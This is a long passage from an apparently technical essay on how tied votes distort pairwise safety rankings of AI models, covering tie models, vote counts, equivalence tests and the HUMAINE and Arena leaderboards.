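Statisticians have argued about a similar problem, how to treat neutral responses in the sign test, which checks whether positive responses outnumber negative ones by more than chance. *On Neutral Responses (Zeros) in the Sign Test* (Randles, 2001) addresses this question. The usual version of the test deletes neutral responses, which is fine for testing whether more people prefer A than prefer B, but not whether the typical person prefers A. In the example, the sign test gives strong evidence that A has more supporters, yet the median voter sees no difference between the models. Reporting that "voters found A safer" would be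 misleading, because only 21% of them did.

### What Arena does now

Arena still rates models with the Bradley-Terry model. LMArena's announcement of its ranking software describes that model and an extension for features such as an answer's style, but no tie model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al.) describes the platform's method as the doubled version of the half-win rule. Arena probably still uses the half-win rule, because the software's sample code fits a Bradley-Terry model directly to the votes, but the announcement doesn't explain how the program codes a tie.

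Arena's error bars account for the low variance of ties. Until July 2025, the leaderboard used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing votes, recalculates the scores each time and measures how much they vary. This works because a tie remains a tie in every sample. Arena then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly identical intervals with far less computation. In their ordinary form, neither method accounts for one person casting many votes.

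In the same update, Arena began giving less weight to battles that appear often in the data and more to those that appear rarely. This stops heavily tested models from dominating the fit but widens the intervals, because a few votes now carry more of the weight.

Arena's newer votes from ordinary chat sessions contain no ties. If the half-win rule applies to the rest of the data, the same two models will look further apart in the chat votes than in the standard battles. With the example's numbers, the gap would be 70 Elo points in the chat votes and 24 in the battles. Combining the two kinds of vote gives a gap between those figures that depends partly on how many votes of each kind there are.

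Since November 2025 the leaderboard has shown a rank spread beside each model's rank. According to Arena, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models score 1100, 1085 and 1060, each plus or minus 10. The first two intervals overlap, so each of those models could rank first or second, and the third model can only rank third.

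Arena describes models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, which is a cautious test. The first two models are tied by this rule, but their scores differ by 15 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that gap has a standard error of about 7.2 and *z* is 2.1, so a direct comparison would show a significant difference.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A narrow lead can depend on very few votes. Jenny Huang's team took 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena and looked for the smallest set whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two votes swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

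Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the team estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking. Refitting confirms any change the method reports, but the search can miss some changes.

In both decisive votes, a top GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly influence a Bradley-Terry ranking because a vote's pull is the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a win exerts an upward pull of 0.05 on its score, while a loss exerts a downward pull of 0.95. An AI judge rated both votes as unlike a typical user's choice. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Broderick suggested that the voters may have misclicked or not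 been paying attention.

Ties have a similar effect under the half-win rule. A tie with that much weaker opponent lowers the favourite's score by 0.45, nearly half as much as a loss. This could be a serious problem for safety rankings, because a very careful model and a careless one may both give harmless answers to a question about pasta. The careful model would then lose ground even though its answer could not have been safer. Discarding the ties removes this penalty.

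The two-vote result comes from a search for the most damaging votes to remove, and random losses do much less damage. Removing a random 1% of the votes, about 575, left the top model unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. In the example with 210 votes for A and 140 for B, an adversary would have to remove 71 of A's wins to put B ahead. The two-vote result mainly means that the top two models were almost level, and a ranking that names one winner hides this.

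Ranking the models by their confidence intervals, as Arena did, made the results more stable, but removing 29 votes still changed the set of models in first place. Other platforms were more stable. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena, which compares models on images, and 92 of 3,355 on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. The team suspects that the better questions and judges explain MT-bench's stability, but it also had only six models, so I would be cautious about crediting the experts alone.

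### Three models: the order can flip

With three or more models, the treatment of ties can change who comes first. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 safety votes on each pair.

| Pair | First model safer | Second model safer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| A and C | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| B and C | 15 | 5 | 80 |

A and B are even against each other, so their results against C determine the order. Among the decisive votes, A beats C by two to one and B beats C by three to one, so discarding the ties puts B first. But A won 20 more votes than C, while B won only 10 more, so A comes first if the ties count. The fitted strengths, with C set to zero, are as follows.

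| Treatment | A | B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |
| Half-win rule | 0.34 | 0.27 | A |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.67 | 0.51 | A |
| Davidson model | 1.05 | 0.84 | A |

When every pair of models has the same number of votes, as here, the half-win rule and the Davidson model both rank the models by wins plus half of ties, so they must give the same order. A has 50 wins and 120 ties, which make 110 points. B has 105 points and C has 85.

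Collecting more votes wouldn't resolve the disagreement. With 100 votes per pair, neither A's lead nor B's is statistically significant. With 2,500 votes per pair in the same proportions, both leads would be significant. A would be ahead by about 4.0 standard errors under the half-win rule, and B would be ahead by about 2.2 if ties were discarded.

The Davidson model doesn't settle the matter either, because it fits these votes badly. With one tie parameter for all pairs, it predicts ties in 65% of the votes between A and C, but the actual rate is 40%. It predicts 68% for A and B and 66% for B and C, but both rates are actually 80%. With a separate tie parameter for each pair, the model could match all three rates. The ties would then have no effect on the estimated strengths, which would be exactly the same as if the ties were discarded, with B in first place. With three AI models, one tie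 factor per AI model, in the style of Ameli and colleagues, would be enough to produce the same result.

So the order depends on whether an unusually low tie rate should count as evidence about strength, which depends partly on what the evaluator wants to know. A is the better choice for someone who wants the largest net number of voters to see an improvement over C. But voters judged A less safe than its opponent in 30 of its 200 comparisons, and B in only 15. Someone choosing a model for a crisis helpline might reasonably care more about how often a model is judged less safe, and none of the four treatments ranks models by that.

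An evaluator should publish the wins, losses and ties for each pair and fit the ranking with more than one treatment of ties. If the order changes, the votes don't support a single safety ranking without a judgement about what ties mean.

### How many votes a tie costs

Ties also make it more expensive to detect a difference. Statisticians measure how much a vote reveals about the gap by its Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the result. Higher information means a smaller standard error. In the Davidson model, write *d* for the gap between A and B and divide all three weights by the geometric mean of the two sides' weights:

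$$\begin{aligned}
\ln P(A \text{ wins}) &= \tfrac{d}{2} - \ln Z \\
\ln P(B \text{ wins}) &= -\tfrac{d}{2} - \ln Z \\
\ln P(\text{tie}) &= \ln \nu - \ln Z
\end{aligned}$$

Here *Z* = *e*<sup>d/2</sup> + *e*<sup>−d/2</sup> + ν, which makes the probabilities add up to one. When the models are equal, *d* is zero and a small change in *d* leaves *Z* unchanged. The slopes are then ½ for an A win, −½ for a B win and zero for a tie. If *t* is the tie rate, each model wins with probability (1 − *t*)/2, so the information per vote is

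$$\frac{1-t}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{1-t}{2}\left(-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + t \times 0^2 = \frac{1-t}{4}$$

A tie between nearly equal models gives no information about which is stronger, so only decisive votes reduce the standard error. On its own scale, the Rao-Kupper model has (1 + *t*)² times as much information per vote, but the gaps between models are smaller by a factor of 1 + *t*. These effects cancel, so it needs just as many votes to separate two models.

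Suppose A would win 55% of the decisive votes in the long run, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The number of decisive votes needed is about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 784$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote between equally matched models. Dividing the result by the share of decisive votes gives the total number of votes needed.

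| Tie rate | Votes to detect a 55–45 split | Votes to detect a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 784 | 196 |
| 10% | 871 | 218 |
| 65% | 2,240 | 560 |
| 90% | 7,840 | 1,960 |

At the tie rates HUMAINE found, a safety comparison would need about 2.6 times as many votes as an overall comparison to detect the same split. This estimate treats each pair of models on its own. Fitting all pairs jointly can reduce the number of votes needed, because other pairs add information, but repeat votes from the same people increase it.

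Forcing voters to choose makes a difference between models easier to detect only if the people who would have tied have real leanings. If they choose at random, the 55–45 split among the 35% of voters with a preference shrinks to 51.75–48.25 among all voters. Detecting that split takes about 6,400 votes, compared with 2,240 when ties are allowed.

Choosing prompts that reveal differences between models is usually better. Jenny Huang's team recommends filtering out uninformative prompts for the same reason. If harder safety questions cut the tie rate from 65% to 30%, the evaluator needs 1,120 votes instead of 2,240. The ranking would then measure how the models handle hard questions rather than ordinary use, which may be what a safety evaluator wants.

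### When one model is never judged worse

Suppose A gets 10 votes, B gets none and 90 comparisons are ties. This could easily happen if A refuses anything remotely dangerous. Under the half-win rule, A gets 55 points and B gets 45, which gives a modest gap of 0.20. Discarding the ties leaves A with 10 wins and B with none, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

The Davidson model fails in the same way. To match the votes, it would have to make B's chance of winning zero while keeping ties at 90%. Lowering B's weight and raising ν to compensate brings the model arbitrarily close to this, so the fit keeps improving without ever reaching a maximum. In the Rao-Kupper model, the gap and the threshold both grow without limit. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps may report a large but finite gap, which depends on when it stopped.

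Votes on other pairs can fix this. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the Davidson model's single tie parameter, ν, has to make the expected number of ties across all comparisons equal the actual number. If the other pairs determine ν, the 90 ties limit how far apart A and B can be, but the gap then depends heavily on those other pairs. It is about 1.83 if they imply that equally rated models tie 90% of the time, and about 0.58 if they imply the 65.5% from the earlier example.

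The other common remedy is a prior, which adds information from outside the data, usually an assumption that very large gaps are unlikely. The simplest version adds a few imaginary votes to each side. Adding half a vote to each side turns a result of 10 to 0 into 10.5 to 0.5, which gives an estimated gap of 3.04. Adding a whole vote to each side gives 2.40 instead, a difference of more than 100 points on the Elo scale.

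I think reporting a lower limit is more honest. If A wins ten out of ten decisive votes, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run share of such votes is 69% to 100%. The gap is therefore at least about 0.81, but the votes don't show how much larger it is. This limit applies only to the cases that voters saw. A model that fails badly once in a thousand conversations would probably get through 100 comparisons without a loss.

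### "No significant difference" is not "equally safe"

When the tie rate is high, an evaluator often finds no significant difference between two models. The models may be equally safe, or there may be too few votes to detect a difference. At a 65% tie rate, ten votes would include only three or four decisive ones. Even if all four went to the same model, two equal models would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight.

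Suppose A gets 180 votes, B gets 170, and 650 comparisons are ties. A has 51.4% of the decisive votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 57%. The models could be equally safe, but A could also be safer by enough that the evaluator would want to know.

To support a claim that models A and B are equally safe, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the votes, the evaluator should choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then has to reject both the possibility that A is better by more than the margin and the possibility that B is. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

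The example fails an equivalence test with a margin of 45% to 55% of decisive votes, because its 90% interval runs from 47.0% to 55.8%, just beyond the upper limit. The votes are therefore not enough to establish either a difference or equivalence. If the models really are equal, an 80% chance of passing the test requires about 857 decisive votes, or 2,450 votes in total at a 65% tie rate. Showing that two models are equal to within five points takes slightly more votes than detecting a five-point difference.

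A developer replacing an old model with a new one may need only half of this test. They would have to show that the new model isn't less safe by more than the margin, but it could be safer by any amount. Under the same assumptions, this takes about 620 decisive votes, or 1,770 votes in total.

Choosing what the margin should measure is harder. An evaluator could instead call two models equivalent if the shares of all votes preferring each one differ by less than five percentage points. The 180-to-170 example passes this test easily, because A leads by one point and the 90% interval runs from −2.1 to 4.1. The votes are the same, but including ties in the denominator makes the difference look smaller.

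This can hide a serious safety problem. Suppose A gets 40 votes, B gets 10 and 950 are ties. A leads by three percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 1.8 to 4.2, so the models count as equivalent. Yet A won four out of five decisive votes, and the difference is highly statistically significant. If most of the ties came from harmless questions and B's 40 losses came from conversations about suicide, it would be wrong to call the two models equally safe.

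## What a tie on a safety question can mean

All the methods described so far count every tie the same way, but voters may choose a tie for different reasons, some of which are unrelated to how safe the models are.

In an old toothpaste trial, reported in *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II*, 26.1% of a national panel voted for neither toothpaste, slightly more than the 25.3% who preferred Toothpaste W. The response sheets showed that the adults who voted for neither had found no difference, while the children had given no information. Anyone who saw only the totals would have assumed that everyone in the 26.1% found the toothpastes equally good.

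### Six reasons to vote for a tie

On a safety question, a tie can mean at least six things.

| Meaning | Example | What it shows about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Someone asks how to make chlorine gas. Both models decline and explain which cleaning products not to mix. | They behaved equally well. |
| Both unsafe | Both models give working instructions for the gas. | They behaved equally badly. |
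| Borderline | Someone asks for a five-day fasting plan. Both models provide one with a few warnings, and the voter can't decide which plan is riskier. | They may differ by an amount the voter can't judge. |
| Different harms | One model reveals a stranger's home address and the other demeans an ethnic group. The voter can't say which is worse. | They differ, but the voter can't rank them. |
| Untested | Someone asks for another word for "happy". | Nothing about safety. |
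| Unexamined | One answer contains a dangerous mistake in its fourth paragraph, but the voter reads only the opening lines. | Nothing about safety. |

A tie is evidence that two models behaved equally safely only when the voter meant that both were safe or both were unsafe. Someone choosing a model would want to treat those two cases very differently. When 65% of votes are ties, as in HUMAINE, the ranking depends heavily on how many ties are of each kind.

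To conclude from a tie that two models are equally safe, an evaluator has to assume five things:

1. The prompt gave the models a chance to differ.
2. The voter could see the difference.
3. The voter was judging safety.
4. The harms lie on one scale.
5. The threshold for a tie is the same across prompts and pairs.

The first four apply to any single vote. The fifth matters once the evaluator adds up votes from different prompts or compares the tie rates of different pairs.

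### The prompt gave the models a chance to differ

Suppose model A refuses to help anyone build a bomb and model B helps everyone who asks. If a thousand people ask them for another word for "happy", the result could be a thousand ties. These untested votes don't show that the models are equally safe, because the prompts couldn't have revealed the difference. Philosophers call a similar failure noncomparability, where the standard doesn't apply to the things being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness.

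A question about a dangerous topic isn't always a useful safety test either. If someone bluntly asks for a bomb recipe, nearly every model may refuse, and the voter will correctly report that both answers are safe. The models might still differ when the same request is disguised as a scene from a novel. A both-safe vote on a very easy safety question therefore provides little more information about the models' safety than one on a question that doesn't test safety at all.

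The best evidence that prompts affect ties comes from general chat. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that ties reflect the question more than the models. They used three public datasets from Arena, with 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 search agents and 30,000 on 17 models that can interpret images. Ties made up roughly 30–40% of each dataset.

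The team ran the votes, in the order people cast them, through four rating systems: Elo, a related chess system called Glicko-2, an online version of the Bradley-Terry model, and TrueSkill, which was designed to match players on Xbox Live. Each system predicted the next vote from the current ratings, then adjusted the ratings after seeing the result. A tie normally pulls the two ratings closer together. The team then ran the systems again without adjusting the ratings after ties, though the systems still had to predict the ties.

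Ignoring ties made predictions more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. It should have made them less accurate if a tie were good evidence that two models are equal. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, the share of votes predicted correctly rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

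The improvement is small, but two checks make it more convincing. Skipping the same number of adjustments at random had almost no effect, so the benefit didn't come simply from using less data. The team also varied how close two ratings had to be before a system predicted a tie, and ignoring ties gave a better trade-off between predicting ties and predicting winners at every setting.

Tang and colleagues then looked for what predicts a tie. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from the text dataset for difficulty and subjectivity, each from zero to five. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated zero for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated zero for subjectivity (risk ratios of 1.37 and 1.35). If other prompts tied 35% of the time, those rated zero for difficulty would tie about 48% of the time. The team reasons that any model can answer a very easy question, and that a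 highly objective question has one right answer for both models to find.

The effect was concentrated at the ends of the scales. Prompts with intermediate ratings didn't differ significantly from the average, while the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties. Across all 106,000 votes, ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the models' ratings, except in the largest tenth of gaps, where they were slightly less common (risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96).

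### What this means for the two tie models

Ameli and colleagues note that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both make ties more likely as the gap between two competitors shrinks. Tang and colleagues found a nearly flat relationship between gap and tie rate, but this is not strong evidence against either model, because both predict only a weak relationship when competitors are fairly close. Suppose two equally matched AI models tie 35% of the time. If one AI model were stronger and won three out of four decisive votes, the Davidson model would predict a tie rate of 32% and the Rao-Kupper model 30%. That reduction of roughly a tenth is similar to what Tang and colleagues found for the largest gaps. A precise comparison isn't possible because they grouped the gaps by percentile rather than by size in points.

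The prompts are a bigger problem, because neither statistical model has a term for them. In the earlier example, A got 210 votes, B got 140 and 650 were ties. Suppose 500 of those ties came from prompts asking for synonyms and recipes. Removing them leaves the evidence about safety unchanged but changes some of the estimated gaps considerably.

| Treatment | Gap with all 1,000 votes | Gap without the 500 untested ties |
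|---|---|---|
| Discard ties, or Davidson model | 70 Elo points | 70 Elo points |
| Rao-Kupper model | 43 | 54 |
| Half-win rule | 24 | 49 |

Under the half-win rule, the lead doubles. A developer could make a safety gap look smaller by collecting votes on more harmless prompts. The Davidson model avoids this problem here only because there are two competitors. With more, its single tie parameter can make a pair look closely matched when it only happened to get many harmless prompts.

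Tang and colleagues didn't test the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. The closest system they tested was TrueSkill, which treats a tie as a difference below a threshold. It gained the least from ignoring ties, which suggests that part of the problem is how Elo and Bradley-Terry adjust ratings after a tie. This evidence is weak, though, because Glicko-2 has no such threshold and gained only slightly more.

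These results may not apply to safety, for three reasons. The votes came from general chat, where people chose the answer they liked better. The difficulty ratings are one AI model's opinion, and they describe how hard a question is to answer, not how hard it is to answer safely. For example, it may be hard to decide whether to explain how to pick a lock, even though the explanation itself is easy.

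The other reason is that the study measured success by how well the ratings predicted votes. If voters consistently mistake a confident tone for safety, ratings that place confident-sounding models higher will predict their votes well. Ignoring ties could improve those predictions without making the ranking a more accurate measure of how safely the models behave.

### The voter could see the difference

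A tie on a safety question doesn't always mean that the two answers are equally safe. For example, a parent asks whether honey is good for a nine-month-old's cough. One model recommends a spoonful before bed, and the other warns that honey can cause botulism in babies. A voter who skims both answers might choose a tie because they are equally friendly. A voter who reads every word but has never heard of infant botulism will also report a tie, sincerely believing that both answers are safe.

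Food researchers have long known that people who report no preference may still have noticed a difference. The standards organisation ASTM says that its paired preference test doesn't address whether people perceive two samples as different. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 consumers pairs of chips and fruit drinks. Some of those who chose "no preference" could tell the samples apart and others could not. On a safety ballot, an expert who thinks a difference is unimportant and a beginner who misses it would both vote for a tie.

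A tie is not necessarily careless either. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose between pairs of gift cards and allowed them to pick more than one option. When there were two options, people picked both 16% of the time. Picking both took them an average of 7.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for picking one. Gerasimou acknowledges that the second click may account for some of the extra time. But one click would have been easier for anyone trying to finish quickly.

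Careless voters are hard to identify from their votes alone. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that making 10% of the votes apathetic could move two of three models by five places on a leaderboard. Apathetic votes often looked just like the arbitrary votes people cast when two answers are hard to tell apart. The paper suggests looking for apathetic users instead, by checking whether the rankings implied by each person's votes agree with other people's. This could also work for safety, if each person votes often enough and unusual opinions aren't treated as apathy.

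### The voter was judging safety

Someone wants to read an ex-partner's email. One model refuses, and the other suggests guessing the password from birthdays and pets' names, which the person has already tried. The person finds both answers useless and votes for a tie. If the question was which answer is safer, this vote is wrong, because only one answer offers help with the break-in. The vote belongs with the unexamined votes because the person never considered safety, even if they read both answers carefully.

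*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react when chatbots refuse requests, shows why this could be common. Participants rated how ethically appropriate the responses were. The way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. The response should affect the ratings, since it is what a safety evaluator wants people to judge. But the ratings barely reflected that the same instructions are more dangerous when given to someone who means harm.

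The participants' views of the model's behaviour were also closely related to their satisfaction. A voter may therefore call two answers equally safe because both were equally pleasant. Asking "which is safer?" doesn't prevent this. It might help to tell voters what counts as harm and have them judge someone else's conversation, since people who have just been refused something they wanted are unlikely to reward the refusal.

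### The harms lie on one scale

When one answer reveals a stranger's address and the other demeans an ethnic group, a voter may choose a tie because they see two serious harms and have no way of weighing one against the other. It makes little sense to treat such a tie as a sign that the two models' strengths are close.

We can use the small improvement argument to check whether such a tie means "equal". Suppose the first model reveals only the street and not the house number. This answer is slightly less harmful, so it should now win if the original answers were equally harmful. If the voter still can't choose, the original answers were not exactly equal.

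This argument has a weakness for rankings, because a small improvement can also leave a tie in place in the Rao-Kupper model if the difference stays below the threshold. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a similar objection in philosophy, that the test can't distinguish truly incomparable options from cases where words like "better" are too vague to give an answer. On a safety ballot, these correspond to the "different harms" and borderline meanings of a tie. An evaluator could try to tell them apart by making the improvement larger. Two borderline answers should soon stop being tied, while answers with different harms might stay tied until one harm is almost gone.

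*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a formal way to represent incomparability. The analyst ranks the options from two points of view and counts one as at least as good as another only if both rankings agree. When the rankings strongly disagree, the options are incomparable. For example, if one answer is worse for privacy and the other is worse for dignity, neither is safer overall. A single list of strengths cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

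People can distinguish indifference from incomparability when a ballot lets them. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare simple gambles. People could choose either gamble, say they ranked the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers based payments on the preferences that people's answers implied and left out the "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to use that option honestly.

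About 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Indifference was slightly more common, at 4.5%. When the two gambles were identical, 93% of people said they ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. For a separate group, the researchers wrote some payoffs as confusing sums, and about half the answers on those gambles were "don't know".

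The most important result for tie models is that people were indifferent between similar gambles, while the gambles they couldn't compare were further apart. Nielsen and Rigotti measured the distance between gambles by how much their payoffs differed. For one reference gamble, the average distance was 6.0 when people were indifferent and 9.2 when they didn't know. Both tie models assume that ties come from similar options, which fits only the ties from indifference. If safety votes contain many "different harms" ties, these models would treat them as evidence that the options are close when they suggest the options are further apart.

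Removing the tie button doesn't solve the problem. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the same people choose, the choices were much more likely to form cycles. Comparisons where people had been indifferent or unsure explained about a third of these inconsistencies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises AI preference data because people generally have to prefer one answer and can't say that two are incomparable.

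Some evidence suggests that harms fit on one scale, but it comes from an AI model's judgements. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) used the Bradley-Terry model to place harms on a single scale of severity, and this described the AI model's comparisons almost perfectly. Human judgements look less orderly, at least across countries. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries and found that they differed significantly over which kinds of content were more severe. Each person might still have a consistent scale, so this is stronger evidence against a shared scale than against any scale at all.

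Evaluators can avoid some of these comparisons by scoring harms separately. *SHARP* (2026) does this for social harm, using AI judges to estimate the harm in each answer along several dimensions. A pairwise ballot could ask which answer is safer for privacy and which is safer for the people it describes. The evaluator would then have to decide openly how much each harm matters, instead of leaving that to each voter.

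If a ballot lets voters say that they can't compare two answers, those votes shouldn't count as half a win for each side. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* describes a scheme in which a vote of "equivalent" gives each option half a point, while a voter who declines to give an opinion leaves the comparison blank. This is a sensible way to estimate the models' strengths, but the evaluator should still publish the number of blanks, since some may come from voters who saw serious harm in both answers.

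### The threshold is the same across prompts and pairs

Voters may pick a winner over small differences in answers about weapons, where one extra detail makes an answer more dangerous, but call similar differences a tie when the topic is diets. The Rao-Kupper model would then have a low threshold for weapons and a high one for diets. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 2, and the gap in strength between two AI models is 1 on both topics. The models will tie in about 20% of votes on weapons and 68% of votes on diets. Two equally safe models would tie in only 24% of votes on weapons. Someone who looked only at tie rates could therefore miss a real difference on diets or infer one on weapons that doesn't exist.

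Borderline votes violate this premise most directly, because the range of answers that voters can't decide between depends on the topic. It also depends on the pair being compared, as Ameli and colleagues found on Arena and Glickman found in chess, and voters' standards can shift over time, as Chen and colleagues showed.

The wording of the question can also affect ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tie rates of 14.4% for logic and 17.6% for rhetoric in a set of 13,952 comparisons of written arguments. The tie rates of AI judges were far less stable. One small model, Mistral-7B, called up to 92% of comparisons ties when its instructions told it to reason step by step, but judges with this tendency stopped favouring ties when the instructions included examples. An AI judge's tie rate may therefore reflect the instructions more than the answers.

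Food researchers measure the threshold with placebo pairs, which are pairs of identical samples that people believe might differ. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) used this method for potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people reported a preference between identical samples even though they could have chosen "no preference". Raters might likewise often pick a winner between identical answers about safety, so we shouldn't expect even perfectly matched AI models to tie every time.

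The share of people who report a preference between identical samples can vary by type of product. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, describe a proposal to measure this share for each type and use it as a baseline, called an identicality norm. They warn that an earlier statistical test based on these norms finds too many false differences unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

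A safety evaluator could do the same by occasionally showing voters the same answer twice and using the tie rate for those pairs as a baseline for each topic. If identical answers about weapons tie 80% of the time and answers from two different models tie 78% of the time, voters are barely distinguishing the models. If the baseline is 95% and the real pairs tie 65% of the time, voters are noticing differences, even though most votes are still ties. These checks also help identify people who avoid the tie button. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, propose removing those people from the results.

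Placebo pairs can't catch people who press "tie" without reading, because a tie is the right response to two identical answers. To catch them, the evaluator would also need some pairs in which one answer is obviously dangerous. For the remaining ties, the simplest remedy is a short follow-up question that lets voters say whether both answers were safe, both were unsafe, the harms were too different to compare, they couldn't decide, or there was nothing to judge. This would add a few seconds to each tie, and the evaluator could then remove the votes where there was nothing to judge before fitting any model.

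## A safety survey in which most votes were ties

Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of HUMAINE's votes on trust, ethics and safety were ties. The ballot had no follow-up question about ties, so they can't tell how many of those voters saw two safe answers, how many saw two bad ones, and how many had talked about something unrelated to safety, such as football. The survey's design and later results from the same leaderboard give some clues.

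### How people compared the models

Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, ran the survey on its own platform and paid participants £9 an hour. It recruited from 22 groups based on age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the US and the UK. One person could belong to several groups, such as 18-to-34-year-olds, Asian people and Democrats.

According to Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the first results, participants could choose any topic relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. They typed into a single box that sent each message to both AI models, so the user's side of both conversations was identical. This makes the comparison fairer but slightly artificial. If one model asks someone in distress whether they are safe, the person's reply also goes to the other model, which may not have asked.

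After at least three turns (the median was six), each person compared the models on task performance and reasoning, on communication style, on how smoothly the interaction went, and on trust, ethics and safety. They then picked an overall winner. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or kept pasting the same message. Petrova's team removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

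The survey produced 119,890 judgements, or 23,978 comparisons with five judgements each. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the 378 possible pairs of models, each pair would get about 63. At a 65% tie rate, only about 22 of those 63 would favor one model over the other. If two models were equally safe, chance alone could easily give one of them 30% to 70% of the 22 decisive comparisons. Detecting a 60-to-40 split takes about 196 decisive comparisons, nearly nine times as many.

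Ranking all the models together helps, because each one took part in about 1,700 comparisons. About 600 of these would be decisive on safety, which gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points on a model's share of the decisive votes. On the overall question, about 1,540 would be decisive and the margin would be 2.5 points.

Votes were spread unevenly across pairs of models. Within each demographic group, an algorithm based on TrueSkill chose the pairs whose result was hardest to predict, so closely matched models were compared more often. Close matches tie slightly more often, but this can't explain why the tie rate was 65% on safety and 10% on the overall winner, because people answered both questions about the same pair of conversations.

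### From votes to scores

Petrova's team ranked the models with an extended version of the Davidson model. It starts with *a*, the difference between A's and B's strengths on one of the five dimensions. A's weight is *e*<sup>a</sup> and B's is *e*<sup>−a</sup>, so the log-odds are 2*a* and HUMAINE's strengths are on half the usual scale. A 60-to-40 split normally corresponds to a strength difference of 0.405, but here it corresponds to 0.203. Converting that to Elo points in the usual way would give a gap of 35 points instead of 70.

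Each dimension has its own tie parameter, ν, which is the same for every pair of models and every voter. For evenly matched models, a 65% tie rate corresponds to a ν of 3.71 and a 10% tie rate to a ν of 0.22. Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter predicted Arena's ties badly, and it may not do any better here.

An AI model's strength can vary between groups of people, so each model gets a small adjustment for every age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. Suppose A is 0.10 stronger than B in general, and the three adjustments for a 25-year-old Asian Democrat favour A by another 0.08 in total. The team multiplies this total by 1/√3 to keep three adjustments on the same scale as one, which gives 0.046. A's advantage with this voter is therefore 0.146. Among similar voters, A should win 57% of the decisive votes, compared with 55% without the adjustments.

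The team used a prior that assumes these adjustments are small, with a typical adjustment for one group moving an even contest to only about 52–48. The adjustments for age become larger only if age groups consistently disagree, which reduces the risk of mistaking a few unusual votes for a real difference between young and old.

The team then weights the adjustments using census data. If under-35s make up 30% of adults, their adjustment gets 30% of the weight for age, however many of them took the survey. This makes the ranking more representative of the two countries, but it can't make up for conversations that didn't test safety.

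The published score is the expected number of points a model would earn from one contest with each of the other 27 models. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point, so the average score is 13.5. Ties therefore pull scores towards the average, as they do under the half-win rule. If every pairing tied 65% of the time, a model that won all its decisive votes would score 27 × (0.35 + 0.325) = 18.2 points.

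| | Trust, ethics and safety | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 65% | 10% |
| Decisive votes per pair, on average | 22 | 57 |
| Lowest and highest scores if every pairing had this tie rate | 8.8 and 18.2 | 1.4 and 25.7 |
| Score of a model that wins 60% of its decisive votes against every opponent | 14.4 | 15.9 |

These limits aren't strict, because the Davidson model predicts fewer ties when two AI models' scores are far apart. But a high tie rate will still bunch the safety scores together.

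### Who calls a tie

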